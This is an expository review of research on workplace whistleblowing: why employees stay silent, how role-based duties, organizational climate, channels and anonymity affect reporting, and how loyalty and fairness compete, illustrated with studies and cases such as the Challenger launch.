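Employees can come to believe that reporting is futile without trying it. *Organizational Silence* (2000), by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, describes workplaces where most employees keep quiet about the organization's problems. In their theory, this silence starts with managers who dislike criticism and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers make decisions alone and dismiss bad news. Employees talk to one another and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort.

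The silence then sustains itself, because managers take the lack of complaints for agreement and employees never see a report succeed. Morrison and Milliken proposed the theory without testing it, but the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner reports that Canadian public servants in later focus groups gave the same two reasons for silence.

People also bring beliefs about speaking up from earlier jobs and from a lifetime of dealing with authority. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five such beliefs, which people often apply without thinking:

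- The boss will take criticism of a practice personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Most of these beliefs make speaking up seem risky or improper, so they explain fear better than futility. The belief about solid data is closer to futility, and it fits the federal survey, where proof was the most common concern. Such beliefs could also keep employees silent after the original reason for their silence is gone. An employee whose last three managers ignored bad news may say nothing to a fourth who would have acted on it.

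### Whether reports succeed

Near and Miceli's *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995) defines a report as effective to the extent that the wrongdoing stops at least partly because of the report and within a reasonable time. A report therefore fails if an inquiry confirms a fraud but the fraud continues, or if the fraud ends only because the company goes bankrupt. Near and Miceli expected success to depend on the reporter, the recipient, the wrongdoer, the wrong itself and the organization. For example, a company should be harder to persuade to stop a practice if it relies on that practice for income.

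Researchers disagree about how much a whistleblower's standing matters. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner cites Miceli and Near (2002) for the idea that experienced employees and high performers have more influence because employers value them and find them credible. But Skivenes and Trygstad's *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market* (2015), a study of 6,000 employees, found that individual power had little effect on whether people reported, whether their reports worked or how others reacted. Position in the organization and institutional factors did matter. The researchers saw this as a reason to maintain codetermination, in which employees have a say in how their workplace is run. The result may not apply in countries where employees have less say.

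None of these studies compares what observers expected with what then happened, so it is hard to tell if the observers' pessimism is accurate. Some evidence suggests that investigators often confirm reports. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) draws on the company's data about internal reporting systems. Investigators substantiated 83% of reports about imminent threats to people, animals or property. They substantiated more than half of the reports in nine of 24 categories. But the harm may have continued even when investigators found a report to be true.

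Official investigators also value reports. When the MSPB questioned the offices of federal inspectors general, one called disclosures its "number one source of information" on illegal activity, fraud and waste, and many credited them with prosecutions and savings. Research on the Australian public sector found whistleblowing more effective at uncovering wrongdoing than audits or supervisors' observation. A typical report may still fail. If 100 reports exposed ten frauds and a year of audits exposed two, reports would be the better source even though 90 of them exposed nothing.

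Complaints from people who went outside their company are more discouraging. *Whistleblower Protection* (Harned, 2014) presents 2013 American data in which 29% of these people said the company had not acted on their report, and 36% said it had acted but left them dissatisfied. However, only about one in five whistleblowers ever reports outside the company, and employees whose internal reports succeeded have little reason to do so.

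Even a reliable success rate would cover only the wrongs that someone reported. If observers tend to speak up when they expect a good response, reporting the other wrongs would probably have been less likely to succeed, and some silent observers were right to expect failure. Others may be too pessimistic because they never hear about successes. Privacy law or a continuing criminal case can prevent managers from explaining what they did, so colleagues may think a successful report failed. Pessimism is probably least justified when an observer can take a well-documented danger to an independent investigator, and most justified when the wrongdoer controls the response.

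### Reporting without expecting success

Some people may report even though they expect nothing to change, because they would feel complicit if they stayed silent or want their objection on record. If speaking up is itself worth 40 to the observer in the earlier example, she will accept a loss of 30 even with no chance of stopping the fraud. In the federal survey, 46% did not say that believing nothing would be done would matter to some or a great extent. Some of them may be people who would report anyway, but others may simply trust their agency to act.

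Such people are also hard to recognize from their behavior. Bjørkelo, Ryberg and colleagues (2008), in *When you talk and talk and nobody listens*, studied a man who reported the coercive treatment of patients inside a Norwegian health organization. When the treatment continued, he reported it outside the organization, then faced retaliation that ended in his dismissal. He may have persisted on principle, or he may have expected outsiders to succeed where his managers had failed. If he expected outsiders to succeed, his doubts about his managers led him to report elsewhere rather than stay silent.

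## Reporting as part of the job

Auditors, safety inspectors and compliance officers often have to report wrongdoing whether or not they expect a report to change anything. The obligation behind this role-prescribed reporting can come from four places:

- *A legal duty* comes from a statute or regulation, and ignoring it can bring a penalty. South African law, for example, obliges external auditors to tell an independent regulator about certain irregularities.
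- *A professional code* comes from the profession, which may reprimand or expel members who break it.
- *A job description* comes from the employer. An internal auditor who finds forged invoices has to report them because that is what the company pays her for.
- *Felt responsibility* is the observer's own belief that reporting is up to them. A cleaner who finds a locked fire exit may feel it even though no rule mentions cleaners.

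Formal duty and felt responsibility don't always coincide. A nurse may have a legal duty she has never heard of, and a compliance officer may think a problem belongs to another department. Surveys usually measure felt responsibility, but lawmakers and employers can change only formal duties.

### Whether a required report is whistleblowing

Suppose an auditor discovers that a sales director has invented orders, and she files the report her job requires. Near and Miceli would call her a whistleblower, but Jubb (2000), in *Auditors as Whistleblowers*, argued that she is not one. Someone might exclude her under the definition in *Whistleblowing* (1999), which requires a person to choose freely to report to someone outside the organization, as an act of dissent and disloyalty. Jubb also thought the label could harm auditors, since many people dislike informers.

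According to the *Position paper* of the Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors, an auditor who takes sensitive findings to senior management, or failing that to the board, is doing normal audit work. She faces a decision about whistleblowing only if they ignore or override her and she considers reporting outside the organization.

Requiring that whistleblowing be a free choice could exclude most of the people whom researchers now study. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) presents results from the larger survey in Australia and New Zealand. Of 4,347 reporters who described their obligations, 24% had reported as part of their role, 56% under some other professional or legal obligation, and only 20% with no particular duty. But the 56% included anyone who cited the ethics of their profession or a general duty of employment, and many of them could probably have stayed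 silent without penalty.

### What a sense of duty changes

The best-known evidence on felt responsibility comes from *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?* (Miceli, Near and Schwenk, 1991), which surveyed 653 directors of internal audit who had seen what they considered wrongdoing. Directors were less likely to report it when they did not feel compelled to, either morally or by their role. They were also less likely to report it if they rated their own performance as below average or worked in a highly bureaucratic organization. Holding the job therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will feel responsible for reporting a particular wrong. But the directors answered afterward, and those who had kept quiet had a reason to decide that reporting had never been their responsibility.

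Results are weaker for ordinary employees asked to report one another. Trevino and Victor (1992), in *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior*, predicted that people would be more inclined to report a peer when the group defined reporting as each member's responsibility. Their two scenario studies gave mixed support, with results that differed by setting. Victor, Trevino and Shapiro (1993), in *Peer reporting of unethical behavior*, found that fast-food restaurant workers who saw reporting as part of their role were more inclined to report theft. Actual reporting, however, was associated with that inclination and with views about punishment. Seeing reporting as part of the role may have led to reports by making workers more inclined to report, or workers may have agreed that they should report and then not done so.

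Professional standing isn't enough to ensure reporting either. In *Whistle-blowing in the Australian Public Service*, Fieger and Rice (2018) found that members of several occupational and professional groups reported less than expected.

Where a duty does lead to reports, it probably does so partly by making clear who should report a problem. If ten people notice that a machine has lost its safety guard, each can assume that someone else will report it, but the safety officer among them can't easily assume that. It probably also helps that a role brings access and expertise. An auditor can demand the invoices behind a suspicious payment and knows which rule it breaks, so she is less likely to lack proof, the most common concern in the federal survey.

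Finally, when reporting is a duty, reporters can tell colleagues that they had to do it, which is easier to forgive than choosing to. They may need this excuse, because in both of Trevino and Victor's scenario studies, people who considered a peer reporter highly ethical also considered that person unlikable.

Brown's data give some idea of whether managers accept the excuse. The table shows the share of cases in which management treated the reporter badly. Governance professionals are staff in audit, compliance, human resources and similar work.

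| Who described the case | Report was part of the role | Other professional or legal obligation | No particular duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who reported | 35% | 49% | 43% |
| Governance professionals who reported | 25% | 40% | 46% |
| Managers who reported | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Managers and governance professionals describing other people's reports | 20% | 36% | 26% |

People who reported as part of their role fared best in every row. Those with some other obligation mostly fared no better than people with none, and among employees they fared somewhat worse. Managers may accept a report from someone they assigned to make it but resent one from an accountant who cites her professional ethics. But the cases probably differed too. Many of the reports people make as part of their role may be routine findings about junior staff, which don't threaten anyone in management.

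### Who brings corporate fraud to light

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tested whether duty, access and expertise are enough for auditors and regulators to expose most large frauds at large US companies. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, removed smaller companies and suits that looked frivolous, and kept 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to identify whose actions first led to its exposure. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* in the Enron case, not Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

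Outsiders or employees, rather than the company's own governance, exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed just over 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of US financial markets, exposed 7%. Together, these two designated monitors exposed about as many frauds as employees did. When the cases are weighted by fines and settlements, the auditors' share falls to 7% and the SEC's to 6%, while the media's share rises from 13% to 24%.

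Lack of information explains part of this. In the researchers' statistical model, groups without inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. Auditors have inside access, but it is limited. The head of one large accounting firm described an audit as a check on the accuracy of financial statements, based on information the company provides. Employees come across other information in their work. *A Word to the Wise*, by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, quotes a letter in which Warren Buffett wrote that the issues raised through his company's hotline were "usually not of a type discoverable by audit".

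Incentives explain more. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterward, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light some other way and 5% of auditors of large companies generally. The first figure rests on only about 16 cases, but the gap is wide. The auditors who exposed fraud also gained no significant number of new clients. Staying silent could do little harm to an auditor's career. Arthur Andersen, for example, promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended for improper conduct in the Waste Management fraud.

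The study doesn't show that people with reporting duties usually fail. It covers only frauds that became public, so an internal auditor who stopped one early would not appear in the data. It also counts all employees as one group, including those who found wrongdoing through their work. At Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee discovered management's misbehavior while trying to maintain safety standards. The study therefore compares outside monitors with insiders, some of whom had duties of their own.

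### When the employer controls the monitor

Internal auditors are more exposed than outside auditors in one respect, because losing their job means losing their whole salary, while an accounting firm that loses a client still has others. *Whistleblowing intentions for internal auditors* (2021) argues that internal auditors need to believe both that someone will listen and that nobody will retaliate. Their expertise doesn't seem to protect them when they go beyond their assigned task, since governance professionals in Brown's survey fared much worse when they had no particular duty to report.

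Independence from management may help. In a study published in 2003, Read and Rama surveyed 129 chief internal auditors at US manufacturing companies. Of these auditors, 71% had received whistleblowing complaints in the previous two years, and investigators found 65% of the complaints to be true. Auditors were more likely to have received complaints where the board's audit committee supported them, for instance by taking part in decisions about dismissing them. Employees may trust an auditor more if the managers she investigates can't fire her on their own. The survey covered complaints from other people, so it can't show how often fear keeps auditors themselves silent.

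When reporting is part of the job, it can also be easier to stop too soon. A compliance officer who tells her department head about a bribe has done what her job description asks, and she may feel that the matter is now his responsibility. If he does nothing, the bribery continues even though everyone has followed the procedure. Other employees also usually report to a supervisor first. In Brown's survey, supervisors received 60% of first reports.

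Professional guidance tells auditors to take concerns further, but they need stronger grounds the further they go. The Chartered IIA says an auditor should have substantial, credible evidence and a legal, professional or ethical obligation before going outside the normal chain of command. In the meantime, directors may not know that anything is wrong. Of 118 Australian board members Brown's team questioned, 60% thought boards should receive regular information on all whistleblowing cases, but only 36% said management provided it.

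### Engineers and the *Challenger* launch

Auditors usually look for rule breaches that have already happened, while engineers may have to warn that a design will fail. Engineers also help build what they are warning about, so a warning can delay their own team's work.

Engineers' professional codes put the public first. In the United States, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code doesn't specify those authorities. Many engineers in American industry also work without a license, so no licensing board can discipline them for staying silent.

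Roger Boisjoly's warnings about the space shuttle show the uses and limits of such a duty. Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, and was an expert on the rubber seals in their joints. After a cold-weather launch in January 1985, he found signs that hot gas had leaked past a seal. That July, he warned the company's vice president of engineering in a memo that a failure could kill people.

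On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch of *Challenger*, he and his colleagues argued in a conference call with NASA that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol at first recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the flight a year earlier. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

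Boisjoly had everything a role is supposed to supply. He knew the seals were his responsibility, he had the data, and he had a recognized way to reach people who could stop the launch. But he lacked the power to make them agree and couldn't prove the seals would fail. The code's next step was also unclear, because the obvious outside authority was NASA, whose managers were already on the call and wanted to launch. Several managers had heard the warning, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know Thiokol had first advised against launching.

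Boisjoly arguably blew the whistle before the launch under Near and Miceli's definition, if knowingly risking the crew was illegitimate. A definition that requires an outside recipient would count only his evidence to the commission. The case can't show how often engineers' warnings fail, because warnings that prevent accidents rarely become famous.

### Whether mandatory duties produce useful reports

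A reporting law can raise the number of reports without exposing more wrongdoing. Suppose employees at a bank report 20 suspicious accounts a year, and 10 turn out to be criminal. If a new law punishes employees for failing to report, they might report 200 accounts to protect themselves, and investigators would have to check ten times as many accounts to find the same 10 criminal ones.

The fraud study offers some evidence that stronger duties can be more effective than this. In October 2002 a new American standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99, gave auditors more responsibility for fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of externally exposed frauds that auditors revealed rose from 6% to 24%. An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), looked at a wider group, everyone with an explicit mandate to detect fraud. Their share rose from 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley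 Act, the 2002 law that tightened corporate oversight, to slightly over 50% afterward.

The auditors' percentages count exposed frauds, so the change went beyond paperwork. But the numbers are small: if both percentages refer to the same 152 cases, they amount to about 7 frauds out of 114 before the standard and 9 out of 38 after it. Arthur Andersen had also just collapsed over its work for Enron, which gave every accounting firm a reason to be careful. The standard also concerned how auditors look for fraud, so the rise may reflect more searching rather than more willingness to report.

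Experiments can separate the effect of a legal duty to report from the effects of events like these. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) tested such a duty, along with incentives such as rewards and protection, on more than 2,000 employees. But the misconduct was hypothetical, so their answers can't show whether a real duty would lead employees to report useful information or to file reports just to protect themselves.

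Even less evidence supports company rules that require employees to report one another. *On the effectiveness of peer reporting policies* (2017) notes that little is known about whether such policies increase reporting. A duty that nobody enforces may have little effect on someone who expects to be disliked for reporting. Enforcing it is difficult because the employer would first have to prove that the silent employee knew about the wrongdoing.

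## Organizational climate and reporting channels

A duty to report is of little use to employees who don't know where to take a report or who expect the recipient to ignore it. Three features of a workplace affect this:

- *Ethical climate*, a term from the management scholars Bart Victor and John Cullen, is employees' shared view of what counts as right conduct in their organization and how people there settle ethical questions. Staff at one firm may ask what the law requires, while staff at another ask what earns the most money.
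- *Psychological safety*, as Amy Edmondson defines it, is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss, without suffering for it.
- *A formal channel* is a route for reports that the organization has set out in advance, with a named recipient and a procedure for what happens next. Hotlines and ethics offices are examples.

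A workplace can have a formal reporting channel, psychological safety, or an ethical climate without the others. Suppose a bank has a 24-hour hotline and a clear policy, but everyone has heard that a director once tried to find out who had called. The bank has a formal channel but little psychological safety. At a small engineering firm, the owner has lunch with the staff and thanks people for bad news, but nobody has written a reporting procedure. This works well unless the owner is the one falsifying test results. Psychological safety doesn't guarantee an ethical climate either, since members of a sales team may speak freely to one another about how they mislead customers.

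### What goes with more reporting

Kaptein (2009), in *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, asked a broad sample of American workers whether they would respond to wrongdoing by doing nothing, confronting the wrongdoer, telling management, calling an ethics hotline or going outside the organization. He also measured eight dimensions of ethical culture, the workplace features that employees see as encouraging ethical behavior or discouraging unethical behavior. Workers who rated their employer higher on many of these dimensions were less inclined to do nothing or go outside, and more inclined to choose one of the three internal responses. The two exceptions were transparency and whether managers lived up to the standards themselves. The model accounted for 27.5% of the variation in intended responses.

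Kaptein's list includes speaking directly to the person responsible, a response that most surveys miss. A nurse who sees a colleague make an honest mistake may point it out to the colleague, who then corrects it. If researchers ask only whom she reported it to, they may count her as a silent observer, even though she solved the problem.

Formal channels seem to work better when they are specific. Miceli and colleagues cite research in which internal reporting was more common where organizations had identified routes for reports, a particular person to receive and follow up on them, and a strong policy against retaliation. An "open-door" policy, which lets employees take any concern to any manager, has none of these features, and most employees don't consider it effective or protective. Yet it was the main internal channel at most of the large American companies in a 1990s survey.

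Brown and his team studied how organizations treat a report once they have it. They analyzed 3,310 cases described by reporters and 2,994 described by managers and governance professionals, from 38 organizations. Support from the organization, especially emotional support from managers, was one of the strongest predictors of whether reporters felt well treated. Investigations that followed fair and consistent procedures were more likely to find wrongdoing and lead to reforms. Support and fairness were more common where people knew the reporting procedures, trusted management to respond and thought their work area rewarded ethical conduct.

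These findings concern treatment after a report, but that treatment probably affects later reporting too, because colleagues notice it. Often, however, they have little to notice. About half of the ordinary employees who had reported either didn't know whether anyone had investigated or believed that nobody had. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board advises managers to tell whistleblowers the outcome even when an investigation finds no wrongdoing, to explain why, and to encourage them to come forward again. Miceli and colleagues similarly suggest publishing accounts of real cases with identifying details removed, but they acknowledge that no controlled studies have tested such advice.

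### Measuring climate and reporting in one questionnaire

Most studies of climate ask the same people, in the same questionnaire, what they think of their workplace and whether they reported wrongdoing or would report it. This can exaggerate the link between climate and reporting, because someone who likes her job may give favorable answers to everything. In the MSPB's 2010 survey, 65% of employees who agreed that they could disclose wrongdoing without making their lives harder counted as engaged in their work, compared with 19% of those who disagreed. The Board interpreted this to mean that a culture supportive of whistleblowing also fosters engagement. It may also mean that contented employees expect the best of their agency.

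Bad experiences after reporting can bias the result in the opposite direction. Suppose two clerks with the same manager both see a theft. One reports it and gets no reply, while the other says nothing. A year later, the first describes the office as hostile to complaints and the second describes it as fine. Their answers suggest that people report more in bad climates, although both clerks work in the same one. The true effect of climate could therefore be larger or smaller than the survey correlation.

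Brown's team took one measure, the strength of each organization's whistleblowing policies, from a separate source. They rated it from a description by a single senior manager or governance professional in each organization. The ratings had no relationship with how well managers and governance professionals thought the organization supported reporters and investigated their claims. The factors that did predict good handling came from the respondents' own answers, so some of those links may reflect a generally favorable or unfavorable view of the employer.

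That can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also described their own training and the clarity of the organization's ethical standards, and neither predicted good handling. One person's description of a policy may also be a poor guide to what the organization does. Among reporters who had little confidence in their organization, a stronger support policy was associated with more support, so written rules may matter most where the climate is bad.

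Studies of training have conflicting results. *Whistleblowing in Emerging Financial Systems* (2026) surveyed 354 bank employees in Qatar and found that training and awareness were the strongest predictors of effective whistleblowing. But this study, too, had the same employees rate both the training and the results. It also combined training with awareness, so its finding may partly reflect awareness of the procedures, which did matter in Brown's data.

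### What hotline records add

Company records avoid this problem because they don't depend on employees' opinions. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, firms also faced fewer lawsuits when reports contained more information and management followed up more often.

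In a press release from NAVEX Global (2019), the hotline vendor that supplied the data, Welch said that more reports suggest a healthier workplace culture. That is plausible, but the number of hotline reports depends partly on how much wrongdoing there is, how willing employees are to report it, and whether they prefer the hotline to their own manager. A firm with very approachable managers might receive few calls. Well-run firms may also both promote their hotlines and break fewer laws, so the hotline may not be what prevents the lawsuits. The study is better evidence against the common assumption that many reports mean a company is in trouble.

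### Where reports go

Most reports never reach a hotline, let alone a newspaper. The table shows whom federal employees told about the most serious wrongdoing they had seen; they could name more than one recipient.

| Recipient | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Higher-level supervisor | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Higher-level agency official | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Union representative | 5.7% | 7.2% |
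| Agency inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Member of Congress or congressional staff | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Law enforcement official | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Government Accountability Office | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Advocacy group outside the government | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| News media | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The pattern barely changed in 18 years. These are shares of all observers, including those who told nobody. Among those who told someone able to act, roughly 1% went to the media.

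Brown's survey in Australia and New Zealand found nearly the same figure. Only 37 people, under 1% of reporters, had gone directly to a journalist, a media organization or a public website, and all had tried internal or regulatory channels first (Griffith University, 2019). In total, 72% of reporters never went outside their organization, 26% reported inside first and then outside, and 2% went only outside. The 26% overstates how many went to officials or the media, because "outside" also included unions and professional associations. About 19% of reporters went to one of these, while 16% went to a regulator or other official body. The organizations had volunteered for the survey and probably had better channels than most, but the federal survey also found that few people went to outsiders.

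### From inside to outside

An employee who goes to the press has usually told several other people first. She starts with her supervisor, who is nearby and may be able to fix the problem the same day. If nothing happens, she tries a more senior manager, an ethics office or a hotline, and then a regulator.

This order has practical advantages. An internal report is less risky for the reporter, as Kaptein notes, and does less damage to the organization. A supervisor already knows the people and the work, whereas an outsider needs an explanation and evidence. The law can reinforce this order. Australia's rules for companies generally protect someone who goes to a journalist only if they have already told a regulator, waited at least 90 days and given notice, although there is an exception for imminent danger.

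People stop reporting at every step, some because the problem is solved and others because they give up or become afraid. Those who go to the press are therefore mostly people whose earlier reports did not solve the problem.

### Anonymity

A report is anonymous if the recipient doesn't know who made it, and confidential if the recipient knows but keeps the name secret. Most employees in the MSPB's 2010 survey wanted their identity protected. The share of reports made anonymously varies. At Singapore's national anti-corruption agency, it fell from 46% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, according to *Whistleblowing in Emerging Financial Systems*. The Amsterdam experiment showed that anonymity doesn't guarantee that people will report.

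Employees who report confidentially have to trust the recipient to protect their identity. About 70% of federal employees believed that an inspector general would keep their identity secret if they asked, compared with 44% for Congress and 23% for the media, even though some American journalists have gone to prison rather than name a source. This may help explain why so few employees go to the press.

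Even when the recipient of a report keeps the reporter's name secret, others may work it out. If only four people attended the meeting where a manager proposed a bribe, he can guess who reported him. One inspector general's office told the MSPB that wrongdoers often identify anonymous reporters this way. Another suggested that anonymous reporters give investigators a list of people to interview and include their own names, so that they don't appear to have started the inquiry. A third advised against anonymity when the employee has already complained to management or when very few people know the facts. In such cases it is better to let the investigators release the name, because a reporter who suffers reprisal can then prove that the officials knew who had reported them.

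Powerful people may also try to identify someone who reports anonymously. The board of Barclays, a British bank, received anonymous letters about the chief executive, Jes Staley, and his recruitment of a friend. Staley told the bank's security staff to find the author. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and a New York regulator fined the bank $15 million. The fines supported anonymous reporting, but employees had also learned that their chief executive was willing to try to identify an anonymous critic.

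### When the internal channel fails

An internal channel can be missing, distrusted or under the wrongdoer's control. A missing procedure may matter least for ordinary problems, because most people tell their supervisor. In Brown's survey, 41% of New Zealand's national public servants knew that their agency had a formal reporting policy, compared with 78% of Australian federal employees, but most other results were similar in the two countries' public sectors.

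Reporting to a supervisor does not help, however, if the supervisor is the wrongdoer. In the MSPB's 2010 survey, 62% of employees said they would be likely to report their own supervisor, and 79% said the same about a contractor. Wrongdoers can also influence formal channels. Sally McDow, a head of compliance at an Australian energy company, told her superiors that managers had asked her to falsify audit findings. By her account, the investigation gave important roles to several senior people implicated in the cover-up. Outside experts later substantiated most of her allegations, but the company called their review "not relevant". The company dismissed her and settled the legal action she then took.

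The two main hypotheses about observers who can't rely on an internal channel are that they stay silent and that they report outside the organization sooner.

Employees whose managers ignore their complaints can learn to keep quiet, as Dennis Gentilin did for a time at National Australia Bank. As a junior employee on a currency trading desk, he told a senior manager that colleagues were misreporting transactions, but nothing happened. He spent the next year doubting his judgment and ignoring the misreporting. He reported again only after a colleague outside his team encouraged him, shortly before the bank discovered losses that reached A$360 million.

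Brown's figures suggest that such silence is common. About 45% of reporters either believed nobody had dealt with their report or didn't know the outcome, but only 28% ever went outside the organization. Even if everyone who went outside belonged to that 45%, about one in six reporters knew of no result and still kept the matter internal. Some may have assumed an investigation was under way, but others had probably given up.

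The evidence that people report outside the organization sooner is more indirect. Miceli and colleagues argue that threats of retaliation don't deter many whistleblowers and drive some to the media or other outsiders. Their example is Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed practices in the American tobacco industry. In NAVEX Global's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, Welch writes that companies with more hotline reports had fewer whistleblower reports to regulators. This would fit good internal channels replacing external ones, but these companies may also have done less wrong.

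Kaptein's results support both hypotheses, since people who thought poorly of their workplace's ethical culture were more inclined both to do nothing and to report externally. The two responses can increase together because different people choose them. For example, if 100 people observe wrongdoing at a company with a trusted internal channel, 50 might stay silent, 48 report internally and 2 report to a regulator. If the company then closes the channel, and 40 of the 48 internal reporters stay silent while the other 8 go to the regulator, external reports rise from 2 to 10 even though the total number of people reporting falls from 50 to 10.

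These studies compare better and worse channels rather than following what happens when an employer removes one, so the proportions of employees who would then stay silent or report externally are unknown. But external reporting is so rare, and silence so common, that silence is probably the more frequent response. Reporting externally is also harder for people who don't know of an outside recipient with the authority to act, or who can't share their evidence lawfully.

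## Loyalty to colleagues and belief in the mission

Employees who know where to report wrongdoing may still hold back because a report would hurt people they like or an organization they care about. People usually call this loyalty, but the word covers at least four attachments, and some of them can encourage reporting. Suppose a nurse at a charity that vaccinates children discovers that one of its field offices exaggerates how many children it reaches.

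| Attachment | What it means for the nurse | Predicted effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| To coworkers | She likes the people in the field office | Less, because a report could cost them their jobs and would feel like a betrayal |
| Commitment to the organization | She wants to stay at the charity and see it do well | More inside the charity, because she wants the problem fixed; less outside, because publicity could damage it |
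| Identification with the organization | She sees the charity as part of who she is | More or less: she may defend its conduct or try to restore its good name, but preferably in private |
| Belief in its purpose | She cares about vaccinating children and would do it just as gladly for another charity | More if the false figures leave children unprotected; less if they seem to help the cause |

The nurse may have all four attachments at once, and researchers often combine several in one scale, which makes their results on "loyalty" hard to interpret.

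### Fairness against loyalty

Much of the research sets loyalty against fairness. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014) treat loyalty as a norm that depends on belonging to a group and fairness as one that applies to everyone. An employee who catches a friend stealing can't fully satisfy both norms.

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five online studies of this conflict. In the first, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28).

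In two experiments, with 142 and 151 people, the researchers randomly assigned participants to write about why justice matters more than loyalty or why loyalty matters more than justice. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the pro-justice essays and 4.47 after the pro-loyalty essays in the first experiment, and 4.67 and 4.30 in the second. These gaps are 0.47 and 0.36 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small to medium. The essays affected willingness to report relatives and friends but made almost no difference for strangers.

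In another experiment, which looked at behavior, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then saw a careless piece of work supposedly done by one of them. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to say that this person had broken the rules and to recommend a ban from future studies (4.36 against 3.72, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations).

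These experiments had no control group that wrote about a neutral subject, so the results can't show whether writing about fairness made people more willing to report or writing about loyalty made them less willing. The careless worker was also a stranger, and participants risked nothing by reporting. In a newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task won't cause government contractors to leak secrets.

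The effect may also be less general than it first seemed. *Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) used similar essays in experiments with 393 and 192 people and found no overall difference between writing about fairness and writing about loyalty. In the second experiment, people who wrote about fairness were more willing than those who wrote about loyalty to report a violation from 24 hours earlier (5.41 against 4.44), but there was no significant difference for a violation from 12 months earlier. The researchers argue that loyalty can favor reporting when people think in broader terms, because they then consider a larger group. They cite Sophie Zhang, who leaked a memo in 2020 alleging that Facebook had let politicians misuse its platform, and who said she was torn between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world. Dungan and colleagues also mention an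 experiment by Hildreth and two coauthors (2016) in which reminding people of loyalty to their group made them more willing to report.

Dungan and colleagues used the MSPB's 2010 survey to test whether moral concerns predicted reporting among federal employees who had seen real wrongdoing. The loyalty scale combined worries about getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation, damaging relations with coworkers and seeming disloyal. Each point on this four-point scale lowered the odds of reporting by about 12%, which would reduce a 57% chance of reporting to 54%. This effect became only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing. Concern for others had the largest effect of the 14 factors in the analysis. Each point on its five-point scale raised the odds of reporting by 32%, which would increase a 57% chance to 64%.

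Loyalty seems to matter more to what people say they would do than to what they actually do. It was the strongest predictor of the same federal observers' answers about hypothetical cases, with a standardized coefficient of −0.19, compared with 0.12 for concern for others. In the researchers' smaller study of 150 American workers, who answered questions about their values before they knew the subject was whistleblowing, the coefficients were −0.41 for loyalty and 0.29 for concern for others.

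The names of the two federal scales are somewhat misleading. An employee who worries about relations with coworkers may fear being shunned, which is different from loyalty. The scale of concern for others partly measured belief in the mission, since it included agreement that public service is important and willingness to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". This suggests that belief in the mission can be associated with more reporting, at least in agencies that exist to serve the public.

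### Closeness to the wrongdoer

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's 2005 meta-analysis found that people who were closer to the wrongdoer were more inclined to report, although attachment to coworkers should discourage reporting most when the wrongdoer is one of them. The result surprised the researchers. Their measure of closeness combined personal closeness with closeness in rank.

*Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) separated the effects of personal closeness and closeness in rank. It pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, all of which measured intentions to report. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to than someone more distant, by 0.46 standard deviations. If one person considered reporting a friend and another considered reporting a distant colleague, the second would be more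 willing about 63% of the time. But people were more willing to report someone near their own rank than a superior, by 0.34 standard deviations.

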